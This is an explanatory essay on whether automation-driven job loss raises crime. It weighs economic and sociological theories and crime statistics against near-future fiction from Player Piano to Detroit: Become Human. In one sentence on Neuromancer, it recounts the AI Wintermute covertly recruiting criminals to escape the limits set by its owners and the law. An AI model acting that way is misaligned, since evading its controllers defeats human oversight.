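# Automation, Job Loss and Crime: Near-Future Fiction and the Evidence

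## Why might automation lead to more crime?

In the British comic *Judge Dredd*, which began in 1977, robots do most of the work in Mega-City One, most citizens have no job, and crime never stops. Many other works of near-future fiction, which extends present trends a few decades to about a century ahead, also combine automation, unemployment and crime. Cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction named in the 1980s that mixes advanced technology with poverty, corporate power and street crime, does so often enough that readers may take the connection for granted. The idea has believers outside fiction too. *Robots and Crime* (Liang, Sabia and Dave, 2025), an economic study of industrial robots in the United States, opens with a remark it attributes to President Bill Clinton, that the march of technology "has led to job loss and increased crime".

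Technological unemployment is the loss of work because machines or software do tasks that employers used to pay people to do. Liang and colleagues note that Adam Smith raised this worry in 1776 and John Maynard Keynes in 1930. It takes several more steps for job loss to lead to crime, and for crime to lead to the ruined cities in the stories.

1. Machines replace workers. This need not happen, since a firm that buys robots may sell more and keep its staff, or hire people for other tasks.
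2. The workers stay jobless or end up poorer. Many displaced workers, people who lose a job because the employer cut or closed it and not through their own conduct, find another one. Others live for a while on savings or a partner's wage.
3. Some of them offend. Most people out of work do not.
4. Offending grows into social breakdown. A city can have more burglaries than last year and still have courts, buses and schools that work.

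The number of people affected shrinks quickly at each step from automation to crime. Suppose, with invented figures, that robots replace 1,000 workers in a town, that 300 of them still have no job a year later, and that joblessness raises a person's chance of committing a crime in a given year from 2 percent to 3. Each jobless person's risk has risen by half, but the town has only three more offenders. In a story where nearly everybody is out of work, the same increase applies to far more people.

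### What counts as crime, and who counts it

US police statistics sort the main offences into violent crime (homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault) and property crime (burglary, theft, vehicle theft and arson). The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) leaves arson out of its estimate of property offences but includes it among property arrests. Robbery counts as violent because it involves force or threats, but people rob for money, so a purely economic motive can raise the violent crime total. Fraud, drug dealing and hacking, which many cyberpunk characters do for a living, belong to neither group.

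The usual measure of crime is the number of incidents that police record. For 2025 the FBI estimated 5.2 million property offences and 1.1 million violent ones. There were about 868,000 arrests for property crime, or roughly one for every six recorded offences, and 414,000 for violent crime. Arrests also depend on policing, so a county that hires more officers can produce more arrests with no change in how much people steal. Liang and colleagues, who measure crime by arrests, checked for this and concluded that changes in policing could not explain their results.

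A lot of crime never reaches the police. The National Crime Victimization Survey captures some of it by asking a sample of households about crimes against them, whether or not anyone reported them. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which sponsors the survey, estimated that there were 13.1 million property victimizations in 2024. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) gives the rate as 97.6 per 1,000 households, of which victims reported 29.8 to the police, less than a third. Reporting varies widely by offence. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, the share reported to the police was 73 percent for robbery and 24 percent for rape and sexual assault. The survey excludes homicides, crimes against businesses, children under 12, and people who are homeless or living in institutions. It therefore misses shoplifting, an obvious crime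 for someone short of money.

Whether crime appears to have risen can depend on the measure used. By Remrey and Tinney's figures, the survey-based rate of violent crime, excluding simple assault, rose from 5.6 to 9.8 per 1,000 people aged 12 or older between 2021 and 2022, while the police-based rate rose only from 3.8 to 4.0 per 1,000 residents. One researcher could honestly report a surge and another almost no change, which is why Lauritsen and Lopez (2025), in *When Crime Statistics Diverge*, recommend looking at both sources. Victims also seldom know whether the offender had a job, so studies that follow individual workers after a layoff have to rely on arrests or court files. Studies of whole towns can use recorded incidents.

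Studies in this field often report an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 percent change in another. Liang and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in robot exposure (the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers expected from a place's mix of industries) raised property crime arrests by 0.2 to 0.3 percent, an elasticity of 0.02 to 0.03. Applied to 2025 arrests, purely to give a sense of size, that increase comes to 1,700 to 2,600 extra arrests nationwide, in a year when recorded property crime fell by 12.4 percent. Liang and colleagues also state the same finding as 4 to 5 percent more property arrests for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, which sounds far more alarming. Together, the two figures imply that one more robot per 1,000 workers was more than a doubling of typical exposure in the years they studied.

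### What a thief gives up

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from anything else they could do with the same time and resources. Offenders, on this view, have the same basic motives as everyone else and face different costs and benefits. Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

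where Y is what the offence brings in, p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is a function that turns money into satisfaction, or utility. With probability p the offender keeps the gain minus the punishment; otherwise the offender keeps the lot. For someone indifferent to risk, who values every dollar alike, the formula shrinks to Y − pf.

Suppose a theft would take a day, yield $200, and carry a 10 percent chance of a $1,000 penalty. Its expected value is $200 − 0.10 × $1,000, or $100. A worker who can earn $120 that day would lose $20 by stealing, and so goes to work. After a layoff, the worker's legal pay for the day is zero, so the theft is worth $100 more than not stealing and, in the model, the worker steals. The layoff has lowered the opportunity cost of crime, which is what an offender gives up by offending, chiefly legal earnings. Lower wages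 can have the same effect without a layoff. If competition from machines pushed the day's pay down to $90, the theft would be worth $10 more than working.

Losing a job can also reduce the penalty for crime. Becker pointed out that people who could earn more outside prison lose more by being sent there. If $400 of that $1,000 penalty consisted of lost wages, a jobless person would face only the other $600, and the expected value of the theft would rise to $140. If the police doubled the chance of punishment to 20 percent, the expected value with the original penalty would fall to zero. The real chance of punishment is probably below 10 percent. US police cleared 17.4 percent of recorded property crimes in 2025, and victims reported under a third of such crimes in the latest survey, so something like 5 percent of thefts and burglaries lead to an arrest or an equivalent result, and fewer end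 in a conviction.

By these sums, almost every unemployed person would steal, when in fact very few do. Becker's formula can account for this because Y includes "psychic" income as well as money, so a dislike of stealing lowers the value of a theft. If a worker's dislike is equivalent to losing $150, the theft is worth minus $50, and the worker stays honest with or without a job. Only people whose dislike is equivalent to less than $100 change their behaviour after the layoff. However, nobody can observe psychic income directly, and assuming enough of it will explain any behaviour after the fact.

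Now give the jobless worker without scruples a benefit of $80 a day, with no conditions attached. Stealing leaves this worker with an expected $180 and not stealing with $80. The gap is still $100, so the benefit changes nothing. Money that arrives either way cannot tip the choice. (A benefit that the state cancels on conviction is another matter, because losing it becomes part of the penalty.)

That conclusion assumes that the worker can pay the bills in the meantime. Economists call it a liquidity constraint when someone has too little savings or credit to cover expenses once income stops. Suppose the worker with $150 worth of scruples, for whom the theft is worth minus $50, has $80 of rent due today and no savings, and that eviction would do $200 worth of harm. Staying honest would now leave the worker $200 worse off, while stealing would leave the worker only $50 worse off, so the worker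 steals. An $80 benefit would pay the rent and remove the threat of eviction, and the worker would stay honest. The same payment had no effect in the simplest version of the model, but here it prevents a crime for as long as it keeps coming. It does so because the rent is due before the punishment. The greater value of each dollar to the poor would not be enough to explain the result, because a fine would also hurt them more.

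### Blocked ambition, distress and empty days

Thirty years earlier, in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), the sociologist Robert Merton had looked for the source of crime in the structure of society. He argued that every society sets goals and rules for how to reach them. The United States urged everyone to get rich, but its class structure closed the legitimate routes to much of the population. Merton's example was Chicago's near north side, where the sociologist Joseph Lohman had studied organised vice. Residents could get little except manual work, with low pay and low prestige, while the vice trade offered a high income.

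Merton listed five ways people respond to this kind of strain. Conformists, who are the majority everywhere, accept both the goal and the rules. Innovators keep the goal but drop the rules, as thieves and racketeers do. Ritualists give up on success but still obey the rules. Retreatists abandon both, as Merton thought vagrants and addicts did, and rebels try to replace the social order with a new one. A factory worker who loses a job to a machine could respond in any of these ways, so even a strong version of strain theory does not imply that mass unemployment leads directly to mass crime.

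Merton also insisted that poverty alone is not enough to make crime common. Merton wrote that southeastern Europe offered fewer chances to rise than the United States, yet poverty and crime were less closely linked there. Merton's explanation was that the poor in rigid class societies do not measure themselves by the same signs of success as the rich. Crime becomes common when a culture sets one standard of success for everyone but keeps many people from reaching it. If that is right, the consequences of automation depend partly on what people still expect of one another. A society that still judged adults by their earnings after the jobs had gone would be in more danger than one that had stopped. An income just large enough to live on would relieve hardship without providing a legitimate way to succeed, so strain theory gives less reason than the rent example to expect it to cut crime.

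*Anomie and Strain* (2003) separates two theories that Merton did not always keep distinct. The theory of strain explains why people with blocked opportunities turn to illegitimate means, which bears on whether displaced workers offend. The theory of anomie describes how rules weaken when a society stresses a goal far more than the legitimate means of reaching it. This weakening bears on whether offending spreads into general breakdown, and it could affect people who never lost a job.

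Becker rejected such explanations, writing that the economic approach did without "ad hoc concepts" such as anomie. Merton had already argued that calculation of advantage and fear of punishment become the only restraints on people once the rules have lost their hold, and that utilitarians mistake this condition for the normal state of society. On Becker's account, a layoff changes behaviour as soon as it changes the expected gains and losses from crime, whereas on Merton's, habits of obedience could hold through a long spell of unemployment and then give way for reasons that have little to do with what stolen goods would fetch.

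Some crimes after a layoff may not be committed for gain. *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio, 2022) lists emotional distress among the possible causes, alongside falling opportunity cost and shortage of money. Distress could lead to assaults and killings with little or no economic payoff, which the rent example cannot explain. Alcohol and drugs may also add to crime by loosening restraint and, as Liang and colleagues suggest, by giving people a habit to pay for.

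Britto and colleagues also consider free time. A job keeps a person in one place for eight hours a day, which leaves less time to get into trouble. Economists call this effect "incapacitation", a term borrowed from prison research. Unemployment insurance provides temporary payments to people who have lost a job and meet the eligibility rules. Recipients tend to take longer to find new work, so they have more free time than unemployed people who get nothing. If free time were the main cause of crime, these payments should increase it, but Britto and colleagues found that they reduced crime in Brazil.

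### Why unemployment could also reduce crime

These theories all deal with offenders. In 1979 the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory, which also considers how other people behave. They argued that an ordinary crime needs a person willing to commit it, a suitable target, and the absence of anyone able to prevent it, all at the same place and time. People's daily habits determine how often these conditions coincide. When more people go out to work, more houses stand empty during the day, and burglary can rise even if nobody has become greedier or poorer. The person able to prevent a crime, called a "capable guardian", is usually a neighbour or somebody at home, and seldom a police officer.

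Cantor and Land (1985), in *Unemployment and Crime Rates in the Post-World War II United States*, proposed that unemployment gives some people more motive to commit crimes but leaves them, and others, with fewer opportunities. People without work spend more time at home, where they guard their property and are less exposed to robbery or assault by strangers. If the two effects are about equal, a study that measures only the net effect will find little or nothing, even if both are large.

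To pull them apart Cantor and Land relied on timing. People start staying at home at once, but savings and benefits should carry most workers for a while before need turns into motive. In the simpler of their equations,

ΔC = a + b₁U + b₂ΔU + e

Here, ΔC is the change in the crime rate from the previous year, U is the unemployment rate, ΔU is its change from the previous year, a is a constant, b₁ and b₂ are the coefficients on U and ΔU, and e is the unexplained remainder. If unemployment reduces opportunities for crime, b₁ should be negative, and if it increases the motive for crime, b₂ should be positive. In US data for 1946 to 1982, burglary, robbery and theft fitted this pattern, and the loss of opportunity outweighed the gain in motive. Homicide and vehicle theft showed only the negative effect. Rape and aggravated assault had no consistent relation to unemployment.

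Cantor and Land's theory is easier to accept than their equation. Greenberg (2001), in *Time Series Analysis of Crime Rates*, objected that many workers have no savings to live on if they lose their jobs. Among Black families with an income of $15,000 or less in 1992, median net worth was zero. Such workers would have a motive for crime within weeks, so yearly figures could not separate the effect of motive from that of the change in opportunity. Cantor and Land's own unpublished monthly data supported this objection, with burglary and theft rising one month after unemployment did. Greenberg also noted that the equation measures motive by the change in unemployment, so it assigns the same motive to someone who has been out of work for years as to someone who has never lost a job, since neither person's situation has changed. This is a serious defect when studying technological unemployment,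 which may last.

The underlying argument holds despite these objections, and it explains how two seemingly contradictory findings can both be true. A displaced worker may become more likely to steal while the town's burglary rate falls, because so many of the neighbours are at home. But unemployed people at home don't protect shops, warehouses or cars parked across town.

The theories differ most over income support, so evidence about benefits can separate motives that a simple rise in crime after layoffs cannot.

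| Theory | Property crime after job loss | Violent crime after job loss | Effect of unconditional income support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker, simplest version | Rises | Rises where violence pays, as in robbery | None |
| Becker, with a liquidity constraint | Rises when money runs out | Robbery rises when money runs out | Less crime while payments last |
| Merton's strain theory | Rises where everyone is supposed to get rich | Unclear; the theory mainly concerns illicit gain | Small if legitimate routes stay closed |
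| Distress | Little change in theft | Rises | Less violence, if money worries cause the distress |
| Free time | Rises | Rises | None, or more crime if people stay out of work longer |
| Routine activity, with Cantor and Land's delayed motive | Falls at first, may rise later | Falls at first, may rise later | Delays or weakens the later rise |

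## How did fiction from the 1950s to cyberpunk connect automation and crime?

Few of the best-known stories about automation feature Becker's thief, who steals because his wages have stopped. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952) and the comic *Judge Dredd*, machines put most people out of work, but the state feeds and houses them. They turn violent out of humiliation in the novel and boredom in the comic. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) and Paul Verhoeven's film *RoboCop* (1987) contain plenty of theft and murder for money, but nobody turns to crime because a machine took their job.

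### Make-work and revolt in *Player Piano*

Vonnegut got the idea while working for General Electric, where he saw a milling machine that ran on punched cards. In an interview that the critic Donald Morse quotes in *Sensational Implications*, he recalled that milling machine operators were then among the best-paid machinists in the world, and that the machine did the job as well as most of them. In the novel, machines have taken over nearly every trade. While its workers fought in a third world war, the United States ran its factories with almost no one in them, and managers learned that machines do secretarial and most junior work faster and more cheaply than people. When the soldiers come home, their jobs are gone. Ten years later, machines are still replacing people in higher positions. Bud Calhoun, who manages a petroleum terminal, invents a device that can do his own job, and the company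 fires him.

The displaced workers of Ilium, New York, live across the river from the factories in Homestead, a district of mass-produced houses. Those with no other income can choose between the Army and the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, a public works scheme that Electric Literature's *How Kurt Vonnegut Predicted the Automation Crisis* likens to the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s. The Corps repairs roads and bridges with far more people than it needs, and in an early scene dozens of its men stand around one small hole in a bridge. Morse points out that the government taxes machine labour heavily, which presumably pays for all this. Homestead is not peaceful despite this support, which implies that crime there has causes other than financial need.

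Theft plays almost no part in the plot of *Player Piano*. The displaced workers riot and wreck machines instead. They had already done so once before the story opens, and the government responded by jailing thousands under its sabotage laws and tightening security at the plants. At the end of the book, the Ghost Shirt Society leads a second revolt. Most of its followers are former factory workers from Homestead, but its leaders, who plan the revolt, are disillusioned professionals who never lost a job to a machine. Lasher is a minister with a master's degree in anthropology. Ed Finnerty is an engineer who walked out of an important post in Washington. Paul Proteus, the figurehead, managed the Ilium factory before the Society drugged and kidnapped him.

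Lasher's explanation of the unrest could have come from Merton. He tells Paul that these people grew up believing competition and productive work gave them worth, and then the machines took away every means of being useful. Moore (2019) describes the same sequence in *The Price of Mechanization*, with automation making more people irrelevant and disaffection following. In Merton's terms, the Corps man leaning on his shovel is a ritualist and the Ghost Shirt is a rebel. The innovator, who wants what everyone wants and steals to get it, is missing, perhaps because everybody in Homestead already has the standard house and appliances.

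The destruction goes further than the rebels planned, as the crowd smashes useful machines along with the rest. Soldiers surround the town, and before the leaders surrender, people are already tinkering with the wreckage to get it running again. Bud Calhoun mends an orange soda machine, which Morse finds bitterly ironic because Bud is about to put himself out of work a second time. The scene also sets Vonnegut's rebels apart from the many real machine-breakers who were protecting their wages. His rebels wanted to be needed, and for one afternoon repairing the machines meets that need as well as wrecking them did.

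For a long time, Vonnegut's premise that machines would destroy well-paid jobs for people of average skill looked wrong. *Technology's Revenge*, in The Wilson Quarterly, recounts that the advanced economies created such jobs for the next two decades. The post-war boom therefore never tested his other idea, that people with a guaranteed living and nothing useful to do will eventually revolt.

### Boredom in Mega-City One

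*Judge Dredd* first depicted idleness as welcome, then as something people resented. In the earliest strips, from 1977, robots do the work and people are glad of it. A senior official, the Grand Judge, remarks that the citizens would not consent to work more than ten hours a week. The first long story has a rebellion, but the rebels are robots. In 1979, in issue 118 of *2000 AD*, the weekly comic that carried the strip, the citizens have the same robots and the same amount of free time, but they hate being unemployed and take up bizarre crazes to get through the day. British unemployment had climbed over the 1970s and would roughly double in the early 1980s, and the resentment stayed in the strip for good.

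Fans usually say that 98 percent of the citizens are out of work. They live on welfare, mostly in tower blocks that hold 50,000 people or more and have their own schools, hospitals and shops, so a person can spend a whole life in one building. The Judges, who are police, courts and government in one, support them grudgingly. In one Christmas message the chief judge asks people on welfare to consider suicide to help balance the budget. Citizens take up crazes such as sky surfing and "simping", which means being stupid for fun. When a craze gets out of hand, the Judges ban it or tax it until only the rich can afford it. Some of the city's crime exists only because the Judges have made a hobby illegal.

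The city's most distinctive crime is the block war, in which the residents of one tower attack another. Boredom helps explain it, as the free-time theory would suggest, but boredom is not usually enough to start a war. The residents are also fiercely loyal to their blocks, and most blocks have a militia to defend the city, so they have rivals next door and the guns to fight them. Routine activity theory would predict a similar pattern, because with tens of thousands of people at home all day, a burglar would struggle to find an empty flat, but anyone who wanted a fight could easily gather a crowd.

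Robots are only one cause of crime in Mega-City One, which is also overcrowded, has survived a nuclear war, stands beside a radioactive desert and lives under a dictatorship. In the strip's history, the government set up the Judges between 2027 and 2031 because violent crime was already rising, some seventy years before the first stories take place. Crime also came before mass unemployment in the making of the comic. Its creators wanted a tougher version of Dirty Harry, which required a city full of criminals, and mass unemployment became a theme only after they had created that city.

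### Who is to blame in *Neuromancer* and *RoboCop*?

When *Neuromancer* begins, Case is out of work and has killed for money. He used to break into computer networks for criminal employers, until he stole from them and they punished him by damaging his nervous system so that he could no longer connect. In Chiba, Japan, he spends his savings on doctors who cannot help him, and in his first month of hustling he kills three people over sums that would have seemed ludicrous a year earlier. His income has stopped and his savings are running out, which fits the idea of a liquidity constraint better than anything in Vonnegut. But he lost his job because he robbed his employers, not because a machine replaced him, and he had no honest wages to lose because the job was itself a crime.

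Technology does contribute to the lawlessness around Case. Night City, the district where he lives, survives because the authorities leave it alone, and Case sees some sense in the theory that they do so because "burgeoning technologies require outlaw zones". On this theory, the district exists so that people can try out new inventions unsupervised. Technology therefore causes crime, but not through unemployment. Wintermute, an artificial intelligence that belongs to the wealthy Tessier-Ashpool family, also recruits Case and the rest of a gang, through a human front man, to help it escape the limits that its owners and the law have placed on it. Gibson gives little idea of how ordinary people earn a living, so any impression that automation has impoverished them comes from the reader.

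In *RoboCop* the villain is a company. Omni Consumer Products runs Detroit's police under contract and wants to demolish the old city to build a new one, Delta City. Dick Jones, one of its most senior executives, protects the gang leader Clarence Boddicker and has him murder a rival at the firm. Jones also offers Boddicker a business opportunity, based on the film's only economic forecast of crime, in which vice follows a hiring boom. Two million workers will soon arrive to build Delta City, and they will live in trailers and want drugs, gambling and prostitutes.

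Automation in the film threatens the jobs of the police. The company's first mechanical officer, the robot ED-209, malfunctions during a demonstration and shoots a junior executive dead. The company then rebuilds Alex Murphy, a policeman killed by Boddicker's gang, as a cyborg, and his former colleagues wonder whether they will be replaced next. After months of deaths on duty and quarrels with the company, they go on strike rather than turn to crime, and looting breaks out while nobody is on patrol. Two of the most violent scenes take place in an abandoned steel mill. Viewers who know Detroit can guess at the layoffs behind it, but nobody in the film explains why the mill closed.

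Both works therefore belong with those in which automation and crime merely appear together. Private wealth connects automation to crime in these stories, because the companies and families that own the advanced machines also hire the criminals, and in Detroit they control the police as well.

### Los Angeles as a cyberpunk forecast

The urban writer Mike Davis tried to turn this kind of fiction into a forecast in *Beyond Blade Runner*, a pamphlet published in December 1992, a few months after the Los Angeles riots. Davis admired how Gibson extended existing trends in *Neuromancer*, and he offered a "Gibsonian" map of Los Angeles in 2019. Gibson in turn wrote that Davis's work was "more cyberpunk than any work of fiction could ever be", as Manaugh recalls in *Geoff Manaugh on Mike Davis*.

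The year 2019 came from *Blade Runner*, Ridley Scott's 1982 film, which had become the standard picture of the city's future. It is an odd film to cite on job losses, because its artificial humans do their forced labour on other planets. Davis objected to the buildings, calling the film "strangely anachronistic and surprisingly unprescient" because its giant towers and flying police cars come from Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* and from American architects who had been drawing an enlarged Manhattan since the early twentieth century. He traced the method to H. G. Wells, who in 1906 imagined the late twentieth century by making everything in New York bigger. But Los Angeles consists mostly of vast plains of ageing bungalows and ranch houses. Magnifying the present will miss how such a place decays, and Davis thought it better to take changes already under way, street by street, and ask where they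 would lead.

Davis based his map on a 1920s diagram by the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, which divided the city into five concentric rings by class and type of housing. Davis kept the rings but added fear as a force that shapes them. He expected downtown offices and plazas to be under constant video surveillance. During the 1992 riots, security staff in the bank towers had already shut steel doors, stopped the escalators and sealed off the walkways, while the crowd broke windows in the old business district nearby. The poorest immigrant neighbourhoods surrounded the centre. Thirty people had been murdered there in MacArthur Park in 1990, and the police admitted that they could not keep up with ordinary burglaries. Districts farther out relied on Neighborhood Watch, and the gated suburbs beyond them had private guards. He expected a belt of landfills and toxic waste past the edge of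 the city, where *Blade Runner* had put evergreen forest.

Davis did connect this future to unemployment, noting that recession had wiped out a fifth of the region's manufacturing jobs and that regional planners were talking about unemployment of 10 to 12 percent for the next twenty years. But he attributed the losses to recession, the decline of military aerospace and companies leaving, some for Tijuana, not to robots. The advanced machines in his Los Angeles belong to the security industry: cameras, office towers that can detect and trap intruders, and satellites that track offenders wearing electronic tags. Politics also matters more to his argument than technology. Voters and both parties had refused to spend public money on poverty, so people who could afford it bought protection instead.

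The most alarming part of Davis's forecast was that scattered neighbourhood violence might turn into organised political violence if hopes of urban reform failed again. He ended with the sound of a first car bomb on Rodeo Drive, but Los Angeles reached 2019 without a car-bombing campaign, and crime across the United States fell for much of the time in between. Walls and cameras can spread without any rise in crime, so a city can come to look like cyberpunk while its streets are getting safer. Davis suspected that many neighbourhoods wanted gates to raise property values, because some estate agents reckoned that gates could add as much as 40 percent to the value of a house over ten years. In *City of Quartz*, his 1990 book on Los Angeles, he had argued that the sense of threat depends on the security measures themselves and not on the crime rate.

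Davis's critics thought he had helped to spread the fear. Rob Sullivan argues that Davis, by portraying all of Los Angeles as a prison, repeats the process he condemns. Salon reported in 1998 that *City of Quartz* had earned Davis a reputation as a prophet because he predicted widespread violence two years before the riots. Other critics disputed his facts. When he returned to *Blade Runner* in the final chapter of *Ecology of Fear* (1998), a local man, Brady Westwater, set up a website with 22 pages of alleged errors. According to The Nation's *LA Story*, nearly all of Davis's critics started from that site. Its first complaint was that the book jacket gave his birthplace as Los Angeles, when he was born in Fontana, an industrial suburb just outside the county. That is a weak objection to a theory of cities, because his birthplace has no bearing on whether unemployment and inequality have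 the effects he predicted.

The criminologist Keith Hayward raised a better objection. Hayward (2004), in *Space*, accepts that cities are dividing and enjoys what he calls Davis's "high octane account of metropolitan meltdown", but argues that Davis and other writers on the subject treat two opposite ways of dealing with poor districts as one. Surveillance is meant to bring people back under control, and it works only on those inside the watched area who know that somebody may be looking and behave accordingly. Exclusion means giving up on a district and guarding its edge, as in John Carpenter's film *Escape from New York* (1981), where the government has made Manhattan a walled prison and left the inmates to themselves.

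Davis's map includes both surveillance, in the satellites that follow tagged gang members, and something closer to exclusion, in the policy of confining homeless people to Skid Row. Close surveillance could raise arrests while crime falls, whereas burglary could rise in an abandoned district and hardly show in the police figures. Readers can't tell from a general forecast of "social control" which of these to expect.

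Hayward also doubts that abandoned places are as lifeless as they look from above. He borrows the term "parafunctional" from the sociologist Nikos Papastergiadis for derelict lots, empty car parks and other spaces that have lost their official use. He points to the skateboarders and graffiti writers who have found new uses for them. Hayward aims this argument mainly at crime-prevention experts, whose diagrams leave out the people, but it also applies to a map of rings, because a district can lose its factories and most of its police and still have residents who know one another and watch the street.

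## What do near-future stories and police scenarios since 2000 predict?

Since 2000, writers have blamed machines for unemployment much more directly than Gibson or the makers of *RoboCop* did, but they still seldom write about laid-off workers who steal. The jobless in these later works live under guard, take drugs, march or beat up robots. The clearest statement that automation will increase theft comes from a police agency, Europol.

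### Confinement instead of crime

In Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), a short novel published online, a program called Manna runs a fast-food restaurant by giving the staff orders through headsets. It spreads to shops, building sites and hospitals, but people still do the work. Mass unemployment comes later, when a chip company releases an $8,000 module that lets machines see. By then about half of American workers hold low-paid service jobs. Robots already had legs, fingers and planning software and lacked only vision, so they can take over most routine service jobs almost at once. Manna stays in use and gives its orders to the robots.

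The narrator, Jacob Lewis, is a teacher turned administrator who keeps his job longer than most. When Manna fires him one Friday afternoon, the network has already determined that he can't pay his next rent, that nobody will take him in and that no other job exists for him. Two robots walk him to a bus, which takes him to a windowless dormitory for the unemployed. He gets half of a room measuring five feet by ten, and three meals a day in a cafeteria. Each building was designed for 76,800 people, and the government is adding bunk beds to double that.

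In Becker's model, a worker with no savings and rent due might steal to avoid eviction. Jacob has no savings either, but Manna moves him before the rent falls due, so he has no need to steal and little opportunity. Residents can go for walks, but if they stray too far, robots turn them back with a polite excuse, such as a flash flood or a rabid dog, and sedate anyone who keeps going. Jacob would expect riots across America, but he explains that there are none because cameras and microphones cover nearly all public space, software searches calls and messages, and the authorities jail people as terrorists for even discussing a protest.

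*Manna* is therefore a story about confinement. The dormitories recall the tower blocks of Mega-City One, but without the block wars, and Brain describes no crime wave among the people inside. Jacob comes closest to an economic offence when he reflects that the robots would have had grounds to arrest him if he had hidden gold under his mattress.

Two visitors then offer Jacob a place in the Australia Project, a second society in which robots also do the work but everyone shares in what they produce. Crime is rare there. A computer that replaces three vertebrae in each resident's neck records everything they sense and do, and robot "referees" monitor the recording in real time. If someone runs at another person with a bat raised, a referee cuts the link between the attacker's brain and muscles before the blow lands. When Jacob remarks that this must reduce crime, his guide agrees emphatically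 and doesn't mention incomes. Residents write their own rules, unlike people in the dormitories. But both of Brain's societies have near-total surveillance, so comparing them can't show whether shared wealth alone would keep crime low.

### Drugs, protest and attacks on androids

*Detroit: Become Human*, a 2018 game by the French studio Quantic Dream, is set in 2038, when androids that look human do most low-status work. Fans often quote its unemployment rate of 37.3 percent. In a master's thesis on the game, Christensen traces the number to a television bulletin that the player can choose to switch on. The newsreader gives it as the national rate, after the American economy lost another 225,000 jobs in October. The fan-run Detroit: Become Human Wiki lists it among facts about Detroit, so readers can easily mistake it for the city's rate. A promotional video set before the game gives a lower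 figure, 28 percent, according to Gaming Nexus' *A troubling interview with the in game designer*.

The newsreader's two numbers imply a slow decline. In a labour force of 170 million, roughly the present size, losing 225,000 jobs a month would raise the unemployment rate by little more than a tenth of a percentage point each month. At that pace, unemployment would take about six years to rise from 28 to 37.3 percent. In the worst months of early 2009, the United States lost jobs more than three times as fast, and unemployment peaked at 10 percent. So many of the game's jobless must have been out of work for years, long enough for savings and ordinary benefits to run out.

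The drug Red Ice is the game's most developed social problem, and it has two links to androids. Its main ingredient is Thirium, the blue fluid that androids need to function, so mass production of androids also supplies the drug trade. And according to the wiki, a magazine in the game suggests that people may take the drug because they are unhappy about losing jobs to androids. Only the second link depends on unemployment, since Thirium would still be widely available if every displaced worker found a new job.

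Todd Williams's story comes closest to a complete chain from automation to crime. He has lost work to self-driving cars and then to androids, he uses Red Ice, and he beats both his household android, Kara, and Alice, the child in his care. His violence brings him no money, so it fits the theory of distress better than Becker's. The game leaves unclear how much of it comes from unemployment. Christensen notes that Todd's wife left him over both his addiction and his lack of a steady job. Job loss does not explain other characters' drug use. Leo, the son of a successful artist, asks his father for money to buy drugs, and a police lieutenant blames his son's death on a practicing surgeon who was too high on Red Ice to operate.

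In an early scene of the game, Markus, an android on an errand to buy paint, meets demonstrators who blame androids for their unemployment. They push him around, and one may kick him in the stomach, depending on how the player behaves (Tompkins, 2021, *Acts of Becoming*). The law in the game treats androids as property, so a prosecutor could charge the attacker with little more than property damage, although the player, who controls Markus, experiences the attack as an assault. Crime statistics for such a city would depend heavily on whether the law classed these attacks as property damage or assault.

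Displaced workers commit only a small part of the game's violence. An android stabs his abusive owner to death. Police shoot androids who are protesting peacefully and raid the derelict ship where they shelter. The androids may also start an armed revolt, depending on the player's choices. Tompkins interprets the game as a story about race, with parallels to slavery, the civil rights movement and the policing of Black Detroit. On that reading, unemployment helps explain why people hate androids, but most of the violence is over whether androids will have rights.

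Christensen also finds a historical model for the unemployment. Detroit lost 134,000 manufacturing jobs between 1947 and 1963, as the big plants automated and moved production elsewhere. Quantic Dream's writers kept the automation and left out the relocation, which makes the story clearer but less accurate about how the city lost its jobs.

### Can a thriller be a forecast?

P. W. Singer and August Cole both write about the future of war. In their novel *Burn-In* (2020), FBI agent Lara Keegan tests a police robot in a Washington where automation has left millions of people angry and afraid. Some of them turn to extremism, and a terrorist exploits the disorder by attacking the computer systems that run the city. Automation leads to political crime here rather than theft, because the radicals want to stop or punish a society that has no place for them, much as Vonnegut's Ghost Shirts do. Keegan's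 husband, a lawyer who lost his career to software, is bitter and takes poorly paid work online but breaks no laws, which makes him a more typical displaced worker than the extremists.

The book's hundreds of endnotes cite research or news reports about the technologies and trends in the plot. Singer and Cole call this kind of writing "useful fiction", or FICINT, short for fictional intelligence. They argue that officials who would never finish a report on automation will read a thriller, and will remember a threat better after seeing characters cope with it.

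The endnotes support some parts of the plot much better than others. They can show that a machine exists, or that economists expect it to replace a certain kind of worker, but they can't show that those workers will join a violent movement, because that depends on how people act in conditions nobody has yet observed. A reader who checks ten notes about sensors and finds them all sound may also trust the political predictions without good reason.

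Each added detail also makes a story less likely to come true. If a plot needs ten independent developments, each with a 90 percent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). Yet readers tend to find a detailed story more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that even professional forecasters made this mistake. One group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between Washington and Moscow than another group gave to a break for any reason.

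*Burn-In* is still useful for planning, just as a fire drill is worth holding in a building that will probably never burn. But the novel isn't evidence of how likely its events are.

### Europol's Europe in 2035

Europol, the European Union's police agency, published *The Unmanned Future(s)* on 8 December 2025. Most of it deals with drones and robots as tools for criminals and the police. Riehle (2026) summarises its findings and recommendations in *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* and does not mention job loss.

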